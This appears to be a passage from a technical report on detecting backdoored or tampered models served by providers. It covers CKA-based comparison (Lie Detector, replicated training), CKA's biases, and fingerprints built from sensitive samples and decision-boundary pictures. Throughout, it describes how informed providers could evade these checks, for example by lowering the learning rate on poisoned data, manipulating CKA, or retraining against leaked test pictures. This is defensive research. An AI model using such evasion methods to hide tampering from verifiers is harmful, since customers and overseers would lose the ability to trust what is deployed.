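Wang and colleagues tested Lie Detector on 20 clean and 20 backdoored copies of ResNet-18 for each of three kinds of backdoor. It made no mistakes on CIFAR-10. On a harder image dataset, it made no mistakes for two of the backdoors and scored 97.5% for the third, with a false-positive rate of 5%, which is consistent with one false alarm among the 40 models.

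The results were weaker for LLaVA, a language model that also accepts images. Detection rates ranged from 90 to 95% and false-positive rates from 0 to 10%. Each attack was tested on only ten clean and ten backdoored models. The best competing method detected 80 to 85%. Wang and colleagues write that their method reached 100% detection across all the designs they tried, but their results include 90% for LLaVA and 80% for Mini-GPT4, another model of this kind.

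They also measured CKA at four depths in the network. The table shows the results for ResNet-18 and for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions.

| Depth | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, backdoored | CLIP, clean | CLIP, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group of layers | 0.974 | 0.945 | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| Second | 0.936 | 0.768 | 0.853 | 0.632 |
| Third | 0.901 | 0.542 | 0.810 | 0.497 |
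| Fourth | 0.872 | 0.427 | 0.795 | 0.314 |

The early layers hardly reveal the backdoor, perhaps because they detect simple features such as edges, which a trigger doesn't change much. Kornblith and colleagues similarly found that early layers, but not later ones, learn much the same features even from different data sets. Lie Detector therefore uses the fourth group of layers.

The method needs the two providers to be independent. If they planted the same backdoor, its trigger might affect both models in much the same way, and the search would find little difference between them. The method also assumes semi-honest providers, who don't know how the customer will look for a backdoor.

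### Two providers or several

Replicated training flags any model unusually far from the honest cluster as suspicious, so it doesn't need to find a trigger. This may be an advantage over trigger searches, which a provider can make harder. Jia and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse, an older search method, missed about half of the backdoored models when the provider cut the learning rate for poisoned data to a hundredth of the normal rate. Lie Detector searches differently, but Wang and colleagues didn't test it against this trick.

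Lie Detector needs only two providers, neither of which has to be honest, while the statistical test in replicated training needs about six honest ones. A customer with only three providers can partly compensate by sending each of them the same job five times. In one trial, a malicious provider returned five identical backdoored models, and the test still identified that provider because the other ten models came from honest providers. The test would probably fail if two of the three providers worked together.

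Lie Detector also works on finished models, whereas replicated training must happen while the main provider is still training the model. Unlike Zest, the distance that Jia and colleagues prefer, Lie Detector isn't restricted to classifiers. Replicated training can handle text classifiers, though. In a small test on news articles, it correctly identified three honest and two malicious providers.

The evidence that detection works against informed attackers is stronger for replicated training. Jia and colleagues simulated providers who knew the method and the exact pictures that Zest used. These providers trained their backdoored models to imitate a clean one on partly covered versions of those pictures. The distances shrank but never reached the honest range.

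Jia and colleagues also tried CKA as the distance. It separated honest from malicious providers and, unlike comparing weights, still worked when malicious providers lowered their learning rate. They recommended CKA or Zest against informed attackers, but they had not found an attack designed for CKA to test it against.

### Changing CKA without changing the model's behaviour

CKA may not withstand such an attack. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) trained networks to make CKA much higher or lower while barely changing the networks' behaviour. A provider might use a similar procedure to make a backdoored model's activations resemble a clean model's, although hiding a backdoor from a trigger search would be harder than raising CKA on a fixed set of images.

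Davari and colleagues also proved that a single unusual sample can lower CKA sharply. Suppose the reference model in the three-picture example gains a third neuron that outputs 100 for picture 1 and 0 for the others, and the next layer ignores this neuron. The model's final outputs stay the same, but CKA falls from 1 to about 0.48, nearly as low as the 0.46 for the model that responded differently to picture 2.

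CKA can also miss important changes. Davari and colleagues cite earlier experiments that removed the directions in which activations varied least. CKA hardly changed, even though a simple classifier that used the remaining activations became much less accurate. A backdoor that relied on these directions could have a similarly small effect on CKA.

These findings undermine the claim, presented as a theorem in Lie Detector (Wang et al.), that the CKA between two models rises and falls with how consistently they perform the task. The claim may often be true of models trained in the usual way, but it can't be a general rule.

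### Too few samples

CKA can also be high for unrelated models. With only two samples, it is always 1 as long as each model's activations differ between the samples. Centring places the two samples' activations at equal distances on opposite sides of zero, so every model's similarity matrix has the same pattern, with a positive number for each sample's similarity to itself and the negative of that number for its similarity to the other.

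A milder form of this problem occurs whenever a layer has many more neurons than there are samples. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a CKA of 0.976 between two unrelated sets of random numbers, each with 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions. Random vectors with that many dimensions are almost at right angles to one another, so the dot product of two different samples is small compared with that of a sample with itself. The matrix of dot products for each set therefore has large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, which makes the two matrices look alike.

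Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for unrelated random data. If both sets have n samples and d dimensions, it simplifies to

CKA ≈ d / (d + n + 1)

For Tang and colleagues' example, this gives 8192 / 8393, or 0.976. A verifier would need more than 73,000 samples to bring the score down to 0.1.

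The debiased version of CKA corrects this. It sets the diagonal of each matrix to zero, because the numbers there describe only a sample's similarity to itself, and replaces the sum in the formula above with a different estimate. Let K̃ and L̃ be the matrices of uncentred dot products with zeros on the diagonal, aᵢ and bᵢ the totals of their rows, and A and B the totals of all their entries. The estimate is

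H(K, L) = [Σᵢⱼ K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ + AB / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

and debiased CKA is H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) · H(L, L)). The terms with A, B, aᵢ and bᵢ do the work of centring. The method needs at least four samples, and it can give results below zero. On the same random data, it lowered Tang and colleagues' score from 0.976 to 0.001.

The choice between ordinary and debiased CKA affects whether a check can detect that two models no longer respond to the same things. When Murphy and colleagues compared image classifiers with recordings of brain activity, they shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures. Ordinary CKA gave similar scores before and after shuffling, while debiased CKA correctly fell to zero. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* reports that adding random noise to a language model's activations raised ordinary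 CKA but not debiased CKA. A verifier using ordinary CKA could therefore mistake noisier activations for a better match.

According to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), the usual debiasing correction can give a similarity score that is far too low when only some of the neurons are available, even if the full sets of activations match perfectly. This could cause false alarms if a provider revealed different neurons from each of the two models. The paper proposes a further correction for the missing neurons.

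### What counts as a high score

A permutation test checks whether chance could explain a CKA score. The test in *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026) shuffles the samples for one model and recalculates CKA, repeating this 1,000 times. If r of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (1 + r) / 1001. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also uses shuffled scores, but to rescale the real score so that anything within the range of chance becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1.

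But these tests only show whether two models' responses to the samples are related at all. A backdoored copy would pass easily, because it responds to ordinary samples much as the original does. To check integrity, the verifier needs to know how similar honest copies are to one another, and can measure this with a pool of trusted models like the one described for outputs.

Debiased scores can also be high for models with no common origin. Tang and colleagues compared seven pretrained language models, none derived from another. Every pair had a debiased CKA between 0.61 and 0.80, averaging 0.69. When they replaced the weights with random ones, the average fell to 0.46, so much of the similarity seems to come from training. They suggest that models learn similar representations because they train on similar text for similar tasks.

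In *REEF*, Zhang and colleagues found an average CKA of only 0.24 between Llama 2 and unrelated models, even though they used the ordinary version of CKA with 200 samples. Random activations would have scored about 0.95. Real activations vary mainly in a few directions, which probably reduces the bias. Tang and colleagues applied the same method to newer models and found an average of 0.72 for unrelated pairs, perhaps because their training data overlap more.

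REEF treats scores below 0.5 as a sign that models are unrelated, but all the unrelated pairs in Tang and colleagues' test scored above 0.5. Debiasing lowered the scores, but those of related and unrelated pairs still overlapped. For example, a small Qwen3 model scored 0.685 with a model from the earlier Qwen2.5 series, but only 0.674 with a version of itself trained to follow instructions. A threshold set for one group of models, number of samples or layer may therefore be wrong for another, so a verifier should reset it whenever any of these changes.

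### A measure that survives modification

Owners use CKA to identify stolen models because it changes little when somebody modifies a copy. Zhang and colleagues measured a CKA of 0.9962 between Llama 2 and Llemma, a version trained on another 700 billion tokens, about a third as many as the original. Versions with only 1.3 billion of the original 7 billion parameters scored between 0.94 and 0.97, and reordering the neurons left the score at exactly 1. When Zhang and colleagues trained a copy to have different activations, it became unusable before it could escape detection.

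These results are good for an ownership claim but a problem for an integrity check. If a provider replaced Llama 2 with Llemma, a substantially different model, CKA would fall by less than 0.004. The score also doesn't indicate how much extra training took place. A version trained on 5 million more tokens scored 0.9950, slightly lower than Llemma, which had received 140,000 times as much extra training.

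A verifier with an exact copy of the approved model could set the threshold at 0.999 and catch both of these versions. But comparing the individual activations, which should match apart from rounding, would reveal much smaller changes. A verifier without an exact copy can't set such a high threshold. In Wang and colleagues' tests, CKA between clean image classifiers was only 0.872 in the last group of layers, so a threshold of 0.999 would have rejected honest providers. Lie Detector can still use CKA because it searches for inputs on which a backdoored model's activations differ much more than those of clean models do.

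## Test inputs chosen to react to small weight changes

A customer who has an exact copy of an image classifier can send the same pictures to the copy and to the hosted model, then compare the labels. With ordinary pictures, this may take many queries. Suppose tampering changes 6 answers in 10,000, in line with the average accuracy loss of 0.06% that Li, Meng and colleagues measured for their one-bit backdoor. Checking 100 pictures would have only a 6% chance of finding a difference. The customer would need more than 15,000 pictures to reduce the chance of missing the change to 1 in 10,000.

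The customer doesn't know the trigger or the targeted class, so they can't choose pictures to match. The 2019 version of *VerIDeep*, by He and colleagues, proposes designing pictures, called sensitive samples, for which the model's answers are likely to change if its weights do.

The customer uses the trusted copy to generate the sensitive samples, then stores the samples and the copy's outputs as a fingerprint. A mismatch between the hosted model's label and the stored one on a single sample is enough to raise an alarm.

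### Measuring sensitivity

Let f(W, x) be the list of outputs that a model with weights W gives for a picture x. If tampering changes the weights by Δw, the best test input is the one that maximises the squared distance between the old and new outputs:

‖f(W + Δw, x) − f(W, x)‖²

The customer can't calculate this because Δw is unknown. However, a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope there, separates the unknown part from the rest. To first order, output i changes by

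fᵢ(W + Δw, x) − fᵢ(W, x) ≈ Σⱼ (∂fᵢ/∂wⱼ) · Δwⱼ

Here, ∂fᵢ/∂wⱼ is the rate at which output i changes with weight j. The approximation leaves out terms in the square and higher powers of Δw, which are very small when Δw is small.

The customer can calculate all these rates from the trusted copy. He and colleagues then drop Δw and treat the squared change in each output as proportional to the sum of its squared rates. This is correct on average if the tampering is equally likely to push the weights in any direction, though a particular change may have a larger or smaller effect. Adding the results for all the outputs gives the sensitivity:

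S(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (∂fᵢ/∂wⱼ)² = ‖∂f/∂W‖²_F

The expression on the right is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix with one row per output and one column per weight, also called the matrix's squared Frobenius norm.

For example, suppose the last hidden layer has three neurons, whose activations for some picture are (2, 0, 1), and the model has three logits. Ignoring biases, each logit equals 2w₁ + 0w₂ + 1w₃, with its own set of three weights. Each logit's rates of change with respect to its weights are 2, 0 and 1, and their squares add up to 5. With three logits, the sensitivity is 3 × 5 = 15. The second neuron's weights contribute nothing because that neuron is inactive, so an intruder could add 100 to any of them without changing the model's output for this picture.

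If the outputs are probabilities instead of logits, the sensitivity also depends on how certain the model is. With the same activations, the sensitivity is 1.25 if the model splits the probability equally between two classes, but only about 0.005 if it gives 0.98 to one class and 0.01 to each of the others. This is another reason ordinary pictures are poor detectors, since a well-trained model classifies many of them with high confidence.

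### Making a sensitive sample

He and colleagues start with a natural picture and repeat four steps:

1. Give the picture to the trusted copy and calculate its sensitivity.
2. Calculate how the sensitivity would change if each pixel changed slightly.
3. Move all the pixels a small distance in the direction that increases the sensitivity.
4. If a pixel value is now below 0 or above 255, reset it to the nearest permitted value.

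This procedure is a form of gradient ascent that changes the picture and keeps the weights fixed, the reverse of training. The loop ends after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the picture differs too much from the original. Each sample took an average of 3.2 seconds to generate on one graphics card, so a set of 500 would take just under half an hour.

Limiting how much the picture can change keeps it looking natural. When He and colleagues removed the limit, the sensitivity rose steeply and then levelled off, while visible flaws appeared in the picture. Even with the limit, a picture that looks natural to a person may still be recognisable to software. In *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) found this for several kinds of fingerprint.

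*VerIDeep* also tested simpler alterations, which were adding random noise to photographs of faces, rotating them and distorting them. All three kinds of altered photograph detected tampering more often than the originals did, but less often than sensitive samples.

Gradient ascent doesn't always find the best picture. *Sensitive Samples Revisited* (Docena, Wahl and colleagues, 2021) points out that the result depends on the starting picture and that the search may fail to settle on an answer. The customer can partly compensate by starting from many pictures and choosing among the results.

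### Choosing a set that covers the neurons

Changes to an inactive neuron's weights don't show in the model's output, so the most sensitive pictures don't necessarily make the best set. The table gives three pictures for the model with three neurons and three logits.

| Picture | Activations | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0, 1) | 15 |
| B | (3, 0, 2) | 39 |
| C | (0, 1, 0) | 3 |

A customer who chose the two most sensitive pictures, A and B, would never test the weights attached to the second neuron. A and C together activate all three neurons, even though C has very low sensitivity.

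He and colleagues therefore choose samples by the neurons they activate. They first generate a large set of sensitive samples and take the one that activates the most neurons. They cross those neurons off, take the sample that activates the most of the remaining ones, and repeat until they have as many as they want. This greedy method doesn't always find the best combination, but checking every combination would take too long.

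In one face recognition model, ten samples activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons, or 80.5%. If an intruder changed only the weights that carry signals from the other 800 neurons, none of the ten answers would change.

Covering every neuron doesn't guarantee detection, because changes to several weights can cancel out. Suppose an intruder raises a logit's first weight by 1 and lowers its third by 2. For picture A, the logit changes by 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, and for picture C it doesn't change either, because C activates only the second neuron. Picture B would reveal the change, since its logit falls by 1, but the greedy method wouldn't add B to a set that already contains A. Using more samples makes it less likely that a change will cancel out on all of them.

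### How many pictures the check needs

He and colleagues tested the method on four tampered models. One was a 16-layer face recognition model with a trojan (a backdoor). Two were the traffic-sign classifiers described earlier, whose poisoned training made them misread stop signs either as any other sign or as "Speed 100km". The last was the image classifier they had compressed to a quarter of its size. The service returned only the top-1 label, and they counted tampering as detected if at least one label differed from the stored answer.

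The table shows how often the check missed the tampering. The last two columns give the number of pictures needed to reduce the miss rate to 1 in 10,000.

| Attack | Missed with 1 sensitive sample | Missed with 3 | Missed with 8 | Sensitive samples needed | Ordinary pictures needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan | 5.93% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 3 | 38 |
| Poisoning, any wrong label | 12.26% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 3 | 166 |
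| Poisoning, one chosen label | 2.20% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 3 | 155 |
| Compression | 48.93% | 4.72% | 0.04% | 25 | 252 |

Most of the reduction in test inputs comes from using sensitive samples rather than from how He and colleagues chose among them. When they picked sensitive samples at random, they needed 6 or 7 to detect the trojan and the two poisoning attacks, and 40 to detect compression. Choosing by neuron coverage roughly halved the number needed for each of the three attacks and reduced the number for compression by more than a third.

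The results for compression are inconsistent. With eight samples, the test missed compression in 0.04% of 10,000 trials. In another experiment, with 100 million trials, it took eight samples to reduce the miss rate to 1% and 18 to reduce it to 0.1%, so the rate with eight must have been between 0.1% and 1%. A customer worried about compression should probably plan to use 18 samples.

The miss rates also don't measure how often the check would fail against new attacks. He and colleagues list only one tampered model for each attack, and the repeated trials appear to vary only the choice of pictures. If so, a miss rate of 0.04% is the chance that the chosen pictures fail to expose one particular compressed model. Another compressed model might be much easier or harder to detect.

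The trojan was not especially well hidden either. If 38 ordinary pictures are enough to reduce the miss rate to 1 in 10,000, the trojan must have changed the model's label for about 22% of ordinary pictures. A backdoor that changed fewer labels would take many more ordinary pictures to detect, and possibly more of the sensitive samples too.

For the attacks in the table, a customer could often use ordinary pictures, since even 252 queries aren't many for one check. A smaller fingerprint is more useful to a customer who wants to repeat the check every few minutes, for example to catch a provider that substitutes a cheaper model at busy times.

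### When the service returns more than a label

In the toy classifier at the start of the report, tampering changed the probabilities but not the top-1 label. Sensitive samples should therefore work better if the service returns more information. *VerIDeep* tested this with a single sensitive sample, and the next table gives the miss rates. The miss rates for the top-1 label alone differ slightly from the 2019 results.

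| Information returned | Trojan | Poisoning, any wrong label | Poisoning, one chosen label | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top label | 5.9% | 12.3% | 2.1% | 49.7% |
| Top three labels | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Top label and its probability, to two decimal places | 0.4% | 11.2% | 0% | 50.2% |
| All probabilities, to one decimal place | 0.2% | 11.2% | 0% | 45.9% |
| All probabilities, to two decimal places | 0% | 11.2% | 0% | 28.8% |

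Comparing the top three labels detected every attack with one picture. The second and third classes often have similar scores, so a small weight change can reorder them or bring in a different class without changing the top class.

The service rounded the probabilities, which made them less useful. The traffic-sign model has more than 40 classes, and most of their probabilities were so small that they rounded to zero. In the compressed model, most of the top probabilities rounded to 100%.

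With two samples, the miss rate for compression was 15.3% when the service returned only the top label, but 30.1% when it also returned that label's probability. Checking both the label and the probability can't miss more changes than checking the label alone on the same samples, so the second test may have compared only the rounded probabilities. A customer who receives both should raise an alarm if either differs.

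### Harmless differences in arithmetic

He et al. claim that their method guarantees zero false positives. They reason that an untampered model always gives the same answer to the same picture, so any difference must come from tampering. They saw no false positives in their experiments, but they ran them all on one server with a single graphics card.

Docena and colleagues call the claim "not quite true", because rounding differs between machines. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that language models gave bit-for-bit identical outputs as long as the type of graphics processor, the software, the number format and the way of dividing work between processors all stayed the same, except for some models that stored their weights as integers.

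Outputs are more likely to differ when the provider uses different hardware. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that one operation gave three different outputs in 10,000 runs with identical inputs on AMD hardware, but was consistent on Nvidia hardware. According to *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026), a model can even label the same input differently on two types of processor.

For a customer who sees only labels, rounding matters only if it changes the top class. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) notes that a numerical difference is harmless if the top class is far ahead. Rounding may be more likely to change the label of a sensitive sample than that of an ordinary picture, because a picture that magnifies small weight changes may also magnify small rounding errors.

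Docena and colleagues deal with this by raising an alarm only if a probability changes by at least one percentage point. They tested this threshold on a network of 61 neurons that distinguished stop signs from speed-limit signs. Storing the weights with 16 bits instead of 32, which is harmless, changed the network's output for their test picture by 0.0007 percentage points, while a trojan changed it by 7.44 points. They used a faster search method on five networks of different sizes, and in each one the trojan's effect was more than 600 times as large as that of the harmless change.

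This suggests that a threshold can separate tampering from rounding, but the networks were tiny and the only harmless change tested was the number format. The threshold also requires a service that returns probabilities. If the service returns only labels, the customer can allow a small share of mismatches, as *Verifying Integrity of Deep Ensemble Models by Lossless Black-box Watermarking* (Lin and Wu, 2022) recommends. But if a fingerprint has only three pictures, allowing even one mismatch means two of the three labels must change before the check raises an alarm.

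For language models that run on varied hardware and software, *DiFR* expects that verifiers will still need statistical tests.

### Changes outside the last layer

He and colleagues calculated the sensitivity only for the weights in the last layer. They argued that every known attack had to change this layer and that the output was most sensitive to it. This was reasonable for attacks that retrain a model, but an intruder who flips one bit in an early layer leaves the last layer's weights unchanged. The flip may still change the activations that reach the last layer, and therefore the label, but the search for sensitive samples does not make this more likely.

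The first-order approximation gives the exact change in each logit when only the last layer's weights change, however large the change, because each logit is a weighted sum of activations. The approximation can fail for probabilities, or when the tampering affects earlier layers.

In earlier layers, one reason sensitivity can fail to predict the effect of large weight changes is that neurons switch on and off. Many networks use neurons that output zero whenever their total input is negative. Suppose a neuron's total input for some picture is −1. A small change to its incoming weights leaves its output at zero, so those weights add nothing to the picture's sensitivity. But a large change could raise the total input to 2, which would activate the neuron and perhaps change the label. A picture's sensitivity may therefore be a poor guide to how the model's output for it changes when an attacker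 retrains the whole model.

*VerIDeep* also tested arbitrary changes by adding random noise to some of a model's weights. The check detected more than 95% of cases in which the noise affected 1% of the weights. However, the model had only one layer, so the test couldn't show whether the method detects changes to layers before the last.

Docena and colleagues replaced the first-order approximation with changes of a realistic size. They assumed that a trojan would raise 30% of the last-layer weights by 0.05 to 0.25 and lower the rest or leave them unchanged. They then used a constraint solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, to find a test picture. The picture had to be close to a given speed-limit sign, and the original model had to still classify it as a speed-limit sign, but the assumed changes had to raise its "stop" logit by at least 1.

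For the network of 61 neurons, the solver found such a picture in about a minute. Even the faster method ran out of computing resources on a network of 181 neurons, so this approach is far from practical for ordinary image classifiers. It still considers only the last layer, and the customer has to guess what kind of attack to expect.

Lin and Wu choose test pictures by trial, without using derivatives. They protect a group of three classifiers that decide by majority vote, which makes tampering harder to notice because the two intact models can outvote the altered one. They make six altered copies of each classifier by training it further, in some cases after deleting up to 30% of its weights. They then try 10,000 candidate pictures and keep those that at least four of the six copies label differently from the original, for at least two of the three classifiers.

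About 11% of the candidates passed this test. The method works with large changes in any layer, because it relies on observed effects rather than predicted ones. In most of the tests, the altered groups gave noticeably different answers from the original, even when Lin and Wu had altered only one classifier. But they used the same kinds of alteration to choose the pictures and to test them, so the results don't show how well the pictures would detect an unexpected attack. A provider could also easily recognise the candidates as tests, because they were random noise or pictures unrelated to the model's task.

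Hoque and colleagues tested sensitive samples on 270 altered models, using only the top-1 label. When the alteration was a *BadNets*-type backdoor, 30.6% of the sensitive samples changed label, compared with 6.4% of ordinary pictures. But when they lightly retrained only the last layer, 0.01% of the sensitive samples changed label, compared with 0.24% of ordinary pictures. Sensitive samples were also worse than ordinary pictures at revealing bit flips and compression.

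The focus on the last layer can't explain the result for last-layer retraining. A more likely reason is that a large change in the scores doesn't always change the label. If two classes have logits of 10 and 2, shifting one of them by 3 leaves the label unchanged, but if the logits are 1.0 and 0.9, a shift of 0.2 can change it. Hoque and colleagues adapted the published code, so differences from the original method may also have contributed. *SDBF* likewise reports that fingerprints based on class boundaries detect tampering much better than those based on gradients.

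## Test inputs near a tie between answers

A customer who sees only labels can test the model with pictures for which its top two classes have almost equal scores. These may detect tampering better than sensitive samples, because even a small change in the scores can change the label.

### Decision boundaries

A picture on which two classes share the top score lies on a decision boundary. Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, define the boundary between classes i and j as the inputs x to which a model with weights W gives equal probabilities:

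fᵢ(W, x) = fⱼ(W, x)

Suppose a model gives a photograph logits of 2.01 for cat and 2.00 for dog, with every other class far behind. One of the weights used to compute the dog logit multiplies an activation of 2, and an intruder raises that weight by 0.01. The dog logit rises to 2.02 and the label changes to dog, even though the probability of dog rises by only half a percentage point. If another photograph has the same activation but logits of 5 for cat and 1 for dog, this tampering raises its dog logit to 1.02 and the label doesn't change. To change it, the intruder would have to raise the weight by more than 2.

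A picture near a tie doesn't reveal every change. If the intruder had lowered the weight by 0.01, the dog logit would have fallen to 1.98 and the model would still have labelled the first photograph cat. When small changes are equally likely to favour either class, a picture near a two-way tie reveals only about half of them. A customer can catch more by sending several such pictures, choosing pictures near a tie between more than two classes, or using pictures from both sides of the boundary.

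### Changing a picture's code until the label flips

Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022), in *PublicCheck*, find near-ties without seeing the model's weights. They use an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses a picture into a list of numbers, its code, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from the code. The method has four steps:

1. Encode an ordinary picture.
2. Search for the smallest change to the code that makes the approved model label the rebuilt picture differently.
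3. Add random noise centred on that change, so that the rebuilt pictures fall close to the boundary, some on each side.
4. Discard pictures that look too unlike ordinary ones, choose one of the rest at random, and store it with the approved model's label.

A single mismatch with the stored labels raises an alarm. Changing the code alters features such as texture or colour temperature, so the resulting images can look more natural than images with altered pixels.

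The amount of noise in step 3 determines how close the pictures are to the boundary. The table shows its effect on the average detection rate, along with the time a graphics processor needed to make one CIFAR-10 picture.

| Noise scale | Detected with 1 picture | With 2 | With 5 | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 65.1% | 95.7% | 100% | 7.8 |
| 0.05 | 59.0% | 94.9% | 100% | 2.1 |
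| 0.10 | 44.5% | 87.9% | 95.5% | 1.3 |
| 0.50 | 30.3% | 53.4% | 84.3% | 0.6 |

PublicCheck detected compression more reliably than sensitive samples did. Wang and colleagues deleted 20% of the weights of a CIFAR-10 classifier and retrained the rest, which changed its accuracy by less than two percentage points. With two pictures, PublicCheck detected the compression 98% of the time, compared with about 84% for sensitive samples and under 10% for random training pictures. PublicCheck reached 100% with five pictures, while sensitive samples did not reach it even with ten.

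The 98% is surprisingly high, because a single PublicCheck picture detected the same compression only 57% of the time. At that rate, two pictures chosen at random would detect it at most about 82% of the time (1 − 0.43²), no better than sensitive samples. Perhaps the pairs often contained pictures from opposite sides of a boundary, so that one could detect a change the other missed.

PublicCheck does not need the model's weights, so it suits a broker who resells a model someone else built. Bai and colleagues see little practical benefit in working without the weights, since the owner has them and can give finished test pictures to a trusted third party. They also warn that a model nobody can inspect may already have been tampered with when the test pictures are made. The fingerprint would then record the tampered model's answers as correct.

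### Ties between several classes

Bai and colleagues' method, IBSF, searches for inputs where several decision boundaries meet. If K classes have exactly equal scores and a change to the weights shifts all their scores at random, each class is equally likely to end up with the highest score. The model's answer therefore still matches the stored label half the time in a two-way tie, but only a tenth of the time in a ten-way tie.

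To find such a point, IBSF takes an ordinary picture, selects the K classes that the model scores highest, and adjusts the pixels within a small limit to maximise the partial entropy

−Σ yᵢ log yᵢ

where yᵢ is the probability of class i and the sum covers only the selected classes. For ten classes, this is 2.30 if each has a probability of 10%, but only 0.50 if one has 91% and the others have 1% each. The search therefore pushes the probabilities towards a tie. It needs the weights to calculate how each pixel affects the probabilities, but the later check needs only labels.

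Bai and colleagues also offer a proof that sensitivity increases with the number of tied classes, K. They measure sensitivity by the cross-entropy between the probabilities before and after tampering, and assume that tampering shifts each probability by zero on average. The expected sensitivity is then log K. But cross-entropy isn't zero for two identical models, and the formula gives log K even without tampering. Log K therefore reflects how uncertain the original model is, not how much tampering changes it. The argument about which class has the highest probability is a better reason to expect an improvement.

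Bai and colleagues made ten tampered models for each type of attack and tested each model 100 times with randomly chosen pictures. The hardest cases included "targeted" attacks, which alter a model just enough to change its answer to a chosen picture. On CIFAR-10, one IBSF picture detected these attacks 35.7% of the time with two classes in the tie and 65.2% with ten, more than double the rate for PublicCheck. With five pictures and enough classes in the tie, IBSF detected every case of all six types of tampering on three data sets.

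Sensitive samples were slightly better than IBSF's two-way ties at detecting trojans, by 3.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10, probably because trojans mainly alter the last layer. IBSF became better than sensitive samples as more classes were added to the tie. It was also much faster. For an image classifier with 307 million weights, IBSF took 8.4 seconds to make one test image, compared with 18.1 seconds for PublicCheck and 193.2 seconds for sensitive samples.

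Placing every test picture near a tie between all the classes would give the strongest reaction, but ties between fewer classes offer more places to put pictures. This variety helps if some pictures leak. When Bai and colleagues trained tampered models to keep the right labels on 1,000 leaked pictures, those pictures eventually detected no tampering, but detection with fresh pictures fell by only about 10%.

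### Steep boundaries

Tampering can change the label of one picture but not another, even when both are equally close to a tie. Suppose the model gives one picture logits of 2.01 and 2.00 and another 20.01 and 20.00. An intruder raises a weight feeding the lower logit by 0.001. That weight multiplies an activation of 2 for the first picture and 20 for the second. The lower logit therefore rises by 0.002 for the first picture, which is too little to close the gap of 0.01, and by 0.02 for the second, which changes the label.

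*SDBF*, short for steep-decision-boundary fingerprinting, looks for pictures of the second kind. It selects the K highest-scoring classes and minimises

variance of their logits − λ · length of the list of their logits

where λ sets the balance between the two parts. Reducing the variance brings the classes level, and increasing the length favours large logits, which tend to go with large activations. The two aims are compatible because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. SDBF also spreads its test pictures over different boundaries, so that they're less likely to miss the same change.

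### Training against modified copies

A customer can also look for disagreement directly, without a formula for sensitivity. Lin and Wu's method, described earlier, kept candidate pictures that several altered copies of a classifier labelled differently from the original. *Towards Stricter Black-box Integrity Verification of Deep Neural Network Models* (He, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduced MiSentry, which adjusts the pictures themselves. According to Hoque and colleagues, MiSentry uses meta-learning, which trains for new cases as well as familiar ones, to make the original model's predictions differ as much as possible from those of a collection of modified models.

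A picture that many modified models label differently may well lie near a decision boundary, though MiSentry doesn't aim for one. MiSentry keeps the entropy of the original model's answer within the range for ordinary pictures. This should make the test pictures less conspicuous, but it rules out many exact ties because their entropy is high. The main risk is that the collection of modified models leaves out the kind of tampering the provider later commits.

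The next table shows results for SDBF on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each figure is how often a single test picture detected the change. "Light retraining" changed only the last layer.

| Method | Light retraining | Backdoor | Fewer bits per weight | Deleted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive samples | 35.4% | 67.1% | 81.2% | 72.2% |
| PublicCheck | 42.5% | 82.4% | 88.3% | 79.6% |
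| MiSentry | 84.9% | 89.8% | 92.5% | 91.3% |
| IBSF, 2 classes | 56.3% | 84.9% | 90.4% | 85.5% |
| IBSF, 10 classes | 88.7% | 91.2% | 91.3% | 93.3% |
| SDBF, 2 classes | 62.1% | 88.7% | 90.5% | 89.4% |
| SDBF, 10 classes | 91.4% | 93.3% | 94.7% | 95.4% |

Tying more classes improved detection more than adding steepness did. For light retraining, going from two tied classes to ten raised IBSF's detection rate by 32 percentage points, while replacing IBSF with SDBF raised it by 3 to 6 points. MiSentry's results were close to those of the ten-class methods.

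Three of the same researchers worked on IBSF, SDBF and MiSentry, so this comparison isn't independent. The rates also depend heavily on the exact test. Sensitive samples caught light retraining of the last layer 35.4% of the time in this comparison, but Hoque and colleagues found that almost none of their sensitive samples changed label after a similar change.

### Pairs on both sides of a boundary

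A picture near a tie between two labels changes label only if the logits shift in one direction, so *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* (Gao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs of pictures on opposite sides of the tie. For example, one picture might have logits of 2.001 for cat and 2.000 for dog, and its partner 2.000 for cat and 2.001 for dog. Raising the dog logit by 0.01 changes the first picture's label to dog, and lowering it by 0.01 changes the second picture's label to cat.

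The method first adds a small layer that combines the model's classes into two outputs, because bringing dozens of classes level at once is difficult. Each customer has a secret key that determines the layer's weights. Starting from random pixels, the method then brings the two outputs level while making them large, for the same reason as SDBF. Finally, it adjusts the image in tiny steps until the answer changes, and keeps the images from just before and just after the change. The customer appears to need the model's scores to use the extra layer, so the method might not work with a service that returns only the top label.

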